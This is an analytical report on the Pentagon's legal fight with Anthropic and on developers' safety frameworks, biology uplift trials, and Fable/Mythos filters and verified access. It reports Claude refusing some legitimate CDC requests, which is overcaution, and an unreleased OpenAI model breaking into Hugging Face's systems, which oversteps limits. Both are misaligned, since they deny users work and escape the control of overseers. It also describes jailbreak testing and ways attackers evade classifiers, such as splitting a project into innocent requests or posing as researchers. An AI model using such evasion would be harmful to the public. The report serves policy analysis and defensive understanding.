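Lin's order gives an example of how that can happen. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no evidence of malice or even negligence. Under the majority's reading that would not matter, because a refusal can disrupt an operation whatever the developer intended. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect"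 of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on 3 June. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

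Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not intend the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

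### Why the rulings differ

The rulings differ largely because the courts applied different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. A company that openly refuses some uses is hardly a saboteur, but it might "manipulate" its product under the majority's broad reading of that word.

Both courts applied the First Amendment to the same events, so the laws do not explain their disagreement over free speech. The majority's best evidence is the 24 February meeting, at which Hegseth made the designation conditional on a contract term. Lin's best evidence is the memo in which Michael complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. Hegseth probably acted because of both the refusal and the publicity, so the result depends on whether he would have gone as far if Anthropic had refused the term quietly.

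The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to almost any AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement gives it more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could neither see nor switch off the model. The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI, but it arguably could under this ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate narrower aims. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that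 the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support a rehearing.

The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but civilian agencies may use it.

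### The phase-out and its costs

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. Other companies' models have replaced Anthropic's in Maven, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its eight classified agreements in May.

Civilian agencies reacted within hours of Trump's post. The personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lin's March injunction halted the ban. By April, according to news reports cited in her order, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat.

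Anthropic forecast that the measures Lin blocked would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence.

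The forecast assumed that all of those measures would stay in force, so it probably overstates the losses since March. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic estimated it had already lost billions of dollars in business. Both figures come from a company trying to prove harm in court. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and Lin replied that her injunction had been protecting it.

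Trade associations told the court that other government contractors had lost contracts and had to rework products that contained Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, although their companies stood to gain from its exclusion.

### How far a developer can hold a limit

Anthropic kept to its limits in the sense that it never signed a contract allowing Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Refusing to sign was also a more reliable safeguard than the old contract, because Anthropic could not check whether the military was obeying that contract.

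The Pentagon was still able to get similar capabilities from other companies after Anthropic's refusal. In February, the official who spoke to Axios conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but only for the months it took other companies to move onto the classified networks. A refusal by all the leading developers would have been much harder to bypass, but OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", with conditions, on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

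Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagree about whether it can also exclude Anthropic from other firms' defence contracts. If the Washington ruling stands, the next developer to insist on a limit could lose both the contract it was negotiating and its work for other defence contractors, even if it has been open about its terms. A large company might be able to afford the loss, but a start-up that sells mostly to defence contractors probably could not.

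Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the litigation leaves open whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without the limits the developer wants.

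## Safety frameworks and the harms they leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all have safety frameworks, which bind the developers, not their customers. The developers wrote them with disasters in mind, such as a terrorist group spreading a virus or a cyberattack shutting down a power grid. None of the six sets a tested threshold for help with conventional or autonomous weapons.

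### From a harm to a release decision

A developer chooses a harm and describes how someone could cause it with a model's help. It then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. It tests each new model against the threshold, applies the safeguards if the model reaches it, and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these steps work for biological weapons.

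OpenAI's framework deals only with "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's main worry in biology is that terrorists or other non-state groups will attack more often using known agents. OpenAI divides the path to such an attack into five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

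A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what the novice could do with the model to what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could make a biological weapon without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

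OpenAI's 2021 baseline lets it count the combined effect of successive releases. If it compared each model with the best one already on sale, every release would seem to add only a little, even if ten together made a novice dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) compares a model with the tools available now, including open-weight models, so the same model can seem less dangerous as competing models improve.

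OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get round the refusals. It runs automated tests first, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission laboratory studies or bring in experts to probe the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and isn't bound by any single score.

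If the group decides the model has reached High, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before release and protection against theft of the model during development. It may train the model to refuse, monitor what users do, or give access only to people it trusts. The group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

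OpenAI first applied the High safeguards for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a computer. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision a precaution.

### Trials of uplift in biology

The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. The early trials found little difference. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks from the five stages of an attack. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 higher for the experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 higher for the students with it, but neither difference was statistically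 significant.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reached a similar result in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research institute RAND. Small teams spent seven weeks planning an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, called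 AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Two trials published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the more realistic one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices did physical laboratory work between June and August 2025. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

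That is about nine people in all, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that using a model multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

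*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested work done at a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between answering questions and doing hands-on work. A model can explain why cells are dying in a dish, but the novice still has to pipette without contaminating them. An attacker would need both kinds of skill, so the laboratory trial is the better guide to the whole task. Both trials used models well over a year behind today's best, so their results probably understate what current models could do without safeguards.

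A trial like this takes months, and developers release models more often than that. They therefore base most release decisions on automated tests, which only approximate what a real person could achieve.

### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's framework (2026) follow broadly the same method as OpenAI's, but their lists of harms differ. To meet new legal requirements, Anthropic also wrote a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework (2026), and OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework (2026).

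| Framework | Harms it tracks | Conventional or autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | "Weapons development" is an example of a key field, but Anthropic tests only for AI research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Not listed |
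| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Not listed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Not listed |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including large-scale scams; loss of control | Not listed |
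| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Not listed, though xAI aims to prevent use for "large-scale violence" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Not listed |

Microsoft uses "advanced autonomy" to mean that a model can do expert work, such as AI research, by itself. The term does not refer to autonomous weapons.

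Anthropic's two lists differ because they have different purposes. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice for the most severe risks. It has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. The compliance framework covers both, because Anthropic wrote it for California's law on frontier AI and other regulations. OpenAI's lists differ in a similar way. The company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 but included manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators a year later.

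The law has made developers' lists of harms more alike. xAI says its four categories come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the compliance frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same four. None of the three companies includes conventional weapons as a category in these lists.

Anthropic mentions weapons development in its threshold for models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It worries that one country could suddenly pull far ahead of others in a field such as energy, robotics or weapons. Code for a small attack drone would fall far below that threshold. Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which it finds easier to assess, and argues that a breakthrough there could quickly lead to the other threats.

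### How developers choose which harms to track

OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's helped shape its own. A harm belongs in OpenAI's main list if it is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can describe a path by which frontier AI leads to it;
- measurable, so that tests of a model can track the danger;
- severe, by the definition in thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars;
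- "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost, or that the same people could not cause it at all, without frontier AI;
- immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta has four criteria because it treats measurability as part of plausibility, which requires that its experts be able to simulate the path to the harm. It considers uplift under the "net new" criterion and again when it sets a threshold, by asking whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the harm.

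A harm can be very serious without meeting these criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list for further research, although a nuclear weapon could kill far more people than the company's definition of severe harm requires. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger on its own.

The criteria also leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI track manipulation. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and its research "nascent", so a company can include a harm before it knows how to measure it well.

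### Applying the criteria to autonomous weapons

Whether autonomous weapons meet the criteria depends on who uses them. A terrorist group might use a model to write software that lets a swarm of cheap, pilotless drones find and attack people. An army might instead use a model under contract to choose targets and order attacks without a person approving each one.

Both are plausible. Models already write navigation and image-recognition code, and Anthropic has blocked users who wanted help with armed drones.

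Hardware limits the harm from a drone attack at least as much as knowledge does. If one drone in ten kills one person, killing 2,000 people would take 20,000 drones. An army can buy that many, but a terrorist group would have great difficulty buying, arming and launching them unnoticed. A group with 200 drones would kill about 20 people at that rate, which is an atrocity but far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A pathogen, by contrast, can spread by itself after a small release, so a few people with the right knowledge could do enormous damage.

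Developers could measure uplift for the terrorist group much as they do in biology. They could give novices a drone simulator, let half of them use a model, and count how many in each group get a drone to find and follow a moving vehicle. Following a vehicle with a drone also has legitimate uses, such as filming a cycle race, but developers have set biological thresholds even though help with growing cells is also useful for making vaccines.

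The army's case is harder to measure because civilian deaths also depend on where commanders send the weapon and what they allow it to attack, and no test of the model alone covers those decisions.

The case for counting an army's use of autonomous weapons as a new harm looks weak, because armies could kill thousands of people long before 2021 and the Israeli Harpy was finding and attacking radars in the 1990s. But OpenAI's criterion also counts a harm as new if frontier AI makes it possible for different people or at a different cost. Meta tracks scams on this basis, because automation could let fraudsters deceive far more people for much less money. A drone attack that once needed hundreds of trained pilots and now needs a few programmers would be new in the same sense.

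Deaths are immediate and irreversible, so both cases meet the last criterion.

The terrorist swarm therefore meets most of the criteria, and the main doubt is whether it could kill enough people. Better and cheaper drones would reduce that doubt, so a developer could reasonably list it for further research, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons. The army's case fails the measurement criterion and arguably the novelty criterion. The more basic problem is that OpenAI plans its safeguards against two main sources of danger, a malicious user and a misaligned model, and its framework therefore leaves out an army acting under a signed contract.

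### Surveillance, ordinary weapons and authorised use

Critics argue that the frameworks concentrate on rare catastrophes and overlook harms already happening. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that debate about the dangers of AI models has focused overwhelmingly on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons, and that this distracts from the military's actual use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets.

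Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk of present harm. The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its comparatively well-established safety framework. But mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons are not among the harms that framework tracks. The limits on these two uses that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon came from its usage policy and contracts.

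Surveillance fits the frameworks especially badly. Suppose a government uses a model to read millions of private messages and identify likely protesters. The damage builds up as people become afraid to speak. No one has to die on the day the surveillance starts, and a later government could stop it, so the harm is neither immediate nor beyond remedy. Meta acknowledges that gradual harms can also be catastrophic, and assigns them to its other safety processes.

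The frameworks also allow developers to place fewer restrictions on customers they trust. OpenAI counts giving access only to trusted users as a safeguard, and xAI may reserve its models' full abilities for a limited set of partners and government agencies. These measures can help keep the models from terrorists, but they don't stop a trusted agency from using a model in harmful but lawful ways.

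Google DeepMind has moved slightly towards covering less extreme harms. In April 2026 it added a lower threshold for CBRN attacks that would cause "significant but not severe harm". It could add a similar tier for conventional weapons but has not proposed one.

The developers say these harms need rules about use. Microsoft puts risks that are "heavily shaped by use case" under its wider governance programme instead of its framework. Anthropic leaves them to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and OpenAI handles political persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. This approach has a good argument behind it, because a model needs the same ability to summarise messages from a company's customers as from a country's dissidents. A threshold for summarising would cover either every useful model or none.

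The answer is less convincing when the customer is a government, because developers relax their usage rules for governments. If the framework leaves military use to the usage policy, and the usage policy allows exceptions, only the contract is left to limit that use, and the public can rarely read it.

A framework can also set thresholds that depend on more than a model's capabilities. Anthropic's table lists "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive things it can access. A developer could set a similar threshold for weapons, requiring a full risk review before anyone connects a model to a system that can fire, whatever the model's test scores. The developer would still need to know about the connection, and it might not if the model runs on a classified network.

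### Who sets and grades the thresholds

Even for the harms they cover, the frameworks leave most decisions to the developer, which writes the threshold, designs the test, judges the result and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At Meta, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes it. Google DeepMind refers only to an "appropriate governance function". One review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version of the company's framework as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

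Some thresholds are too vague for an outsider to check. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure for how much. xAI (2025) promised quantitative thresholds in its December 2025 framework. The June 2026 version mentions thresholds and risk tiers, but its sections on assessing risk give no numbers for them.

Developers can also change a threshold, or the safeguards attached to it, when a model is close to reaching it. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) describes the exclusion as a minor revision.

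Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It now commits to a delay mainly if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Promises to pause had been common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve earlier frameworks and found conditions for halting in eight of them.

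That is a serious argument, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for it. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may count a rival's weak safeguards as a reason its own release adds little danger. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one still influences everyone's standards.

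GPT-6 Astra was a practical test of OpenAI's grading of its own models. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

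OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, holding back its largest planned training run, and requiring its strictest security for all work on Astra. Many Astra workloads remained on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

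OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework. The framework slowed OpenAI down at considerable cost, and the new protections may be adequate, but the public had no agreed standard to compare them with because OpenAI was still developing one while it prepared the release.

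*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its specialist preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

Developers have good reasons to do the grading themselves. They know their models best, and the science of testing is still immature, so a fixed rule might be wrong. Anthropic has also published its own failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work. In February 2026 it admitted that showing a model had not crossed one of its AI research thresholds now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". These disclosures help outsiders, but they depend on the company's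 willingness to keep making them.

Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its policy requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also ask for such a review.

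OpenAI went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They will examine how its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Those subjects do not include which harms OpenAI's safety framework covers, so the assessors could find every safeguard sound without considering conventional weapons.

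## Filters and verified access for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI promote their models as tools for medical research and for defending computer networks. Both fields are dual-use. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The same models can therefore reach the capability thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. Both companies filter what the general public can get from a model, then relax the filters for people whose identity and purpose they have checked, which is called *verified access*, or trusted access.

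### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Fable, but only users Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both start at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens.

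If Fable's filters flag a request, an older and less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The substitution has little effect on most work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The previous pair differed more on a test of coding tasks, with Fable 5.1 scoring 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scoring 60.9%.

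In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted to give them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026).

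Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a known flaw in the core of Windows into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It had changed its view of its own safeguards by 9 June, when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners.

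### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital suspects a flaw in the software that books appointments. She gives Fable 5.2 the source code and asks it to find the flaw, then write a working exploit so she can prove to her managers that the repair is urgent. A criminal with a copy of the code could send the same request.

The first layer is the model's training. Developers train a model on examples of harmful and harmless requests and reward the responses they want, so it learns to decline some requests and answer others in part. For example, it might explain a software flaw and how to fix it but not write an exploit for it. OpenAI moved towards partial answers with GPT-5 in August 2025, training the model to consider whether its answer would be safe instead of mainly guessing what the user intended.

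The second layer is a classifier that checks the request. It is separate from the main model, so a user who talks the model out of a refusal does not automatically get past the classifier. Fable has been allowed to look for flaws since version 5.1, so the engineer's first question should go through, but the second should not. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists three kinds of work that the company still redirects to Opus models: writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points), and searching compiled programs for flaws. The exploit request therefore goes to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the engineer about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it might not write the exploit either.

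A classifier can also check the answer as the model writes it. This is useful when the request reveals little about what the answer will contain, as when a user tells the model to continue a long task and the next step is an exploit.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default so that its staff can later review suspicious activity that the classifiers flag. It logs every time a person looks at the data and does not train new models on it. Some business customers will instead be able to store the data on their own cloud servers under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's automated monitoring still runs there, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects confidential information, such as a bank's, but it is a weaker check if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse.

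If the filters keep blocking the engineer, she can apply for wider access. In an e-mail to one applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it had adjusted its safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".

### Where a classifier draws its line

To build a classifier, Anthropic writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. It produces training examples from these rules, trains the classifier on them and tests the result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, borderline but very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. The classifier blocks the first two groups and, as a safety margin, some of the third.

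At launch the margin was so wide that Fable 5 passed nearly all biology questions to Opus. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might use a model for highly risky research, and because models had become better at practical scientific work.

It illustrated the second reason with a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Without being trained for the task, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

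In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and could support doctors in clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

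Much of that research is hard to tell apart from weapons work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks every request to isolate a toxin would also block research into similar drugs. With any given classifier, a developer can catch more harmful requests only by blocking more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, it needs a more accurate classifier.

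### What the tests have measured

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in January 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company tested a Claude model with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round its safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

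A sequel, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. Anthropic reported that this system used about one-fortieth as much computation as the full classifier it started from, and refused 0.05% of real traffic. These systems covered a narrower range of subjects than Fable's classifiers do, so their low refusal rates do not apply to Fable. Anthropic's announcements for the Fable models do not include a figure for added computation.

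Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This figure includes interventions on requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and on suspected attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. The rate varied widely between users, from novelists who might never notice the filters to virologists who would have met them in almost every session.

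Most interventions must involve harmless users, because few people are planning serious harm. Suppose the classifiers intervene in 40,000 of a million sessions, and 20 sessions involve someone planning an attack. Even if the classifiers catch all 20, the other 39,980 interventions are false alarms or affect honest people doing dual-use work. Anthropic can accept that ratio because those people still get an answer from Opus, but it could not reasonably close 40,000 accounts on the same evidence.

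The number of interventions has since fallen. Anthropic said in August that its new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. When it launched Fable 5.1, it gave the same figure only for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. It also reported about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that drop came from a policy change that let Fable look for software flaws, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

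Fable 5 has done well in tests of its resistance to attack, with some exceptions. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests) in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test. In Anthropic's own trials, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with a short, mostly simple hacking task, and Fable resisted better than earlier public models. Anthropic reported that no jailbreaks succeeded on more complex and realistic tasks, but made no such claim for the simpler ones.

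Two outside organisations and the testing company Gray Swan looked for weaknesses in Fable 5.1, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when it is longer and the testers are more skilled. Criminals and intelligence services may search for more than 1,000 hours, and they will not report what they find.

### How the filters fail

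Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can notice and stop them before they are widely used. Monitoring after release must therefore support the classifiers, particularly against attackers who split a harmful project into many requests that each look innocent.

Classifiers also cannot identify who is making a request, so a skilled attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such states employ scientists who know how a legitimate request sounds. An expert quoted by The New York Times warned that AI could let people "hide in plain sight" while using seemingly legitimate research to create new pathogens.

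Sending a request to a weaker model helps only if that model is much less capable or has good safeguards. The gap in capability can be fairly small. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% at rediscovering known software flaws, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. On a protein design task, the scores were 85.1% and 82.6%. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that answer in place of Fable, but as Anthropic improves its cheaper models, it will have to filter them nearly as strictly. It already offers verified access to a less restricted Opus 5.5.

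### Verified access for security work

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. According to Cycode, a software security company that joined the program, the filters block two kinds of activity. The first, which includes writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, has almost no defensive use and stays blocked even for verified users. The second, which includes exploiting a flaw to show that it is real, is also a normal part of defensive work, and verified users can get permission for it.

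Since October the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
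| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work, secure logins | Also the testing team's record, staff background checks and control of devices | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

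The hospital engineer could apply for Defense Access to check whether the flaw is real. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. If she wants to write exploits regularly, the hospital has to apply for Red Team Access. It would have to prove that it has a serious security programme, name the testing team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

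Approval covers only the customer's own systems and independent research into flaws. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers send prompts to the less restricted model. Otherwise one verified firm could pass its access on to thousands of unverified people.

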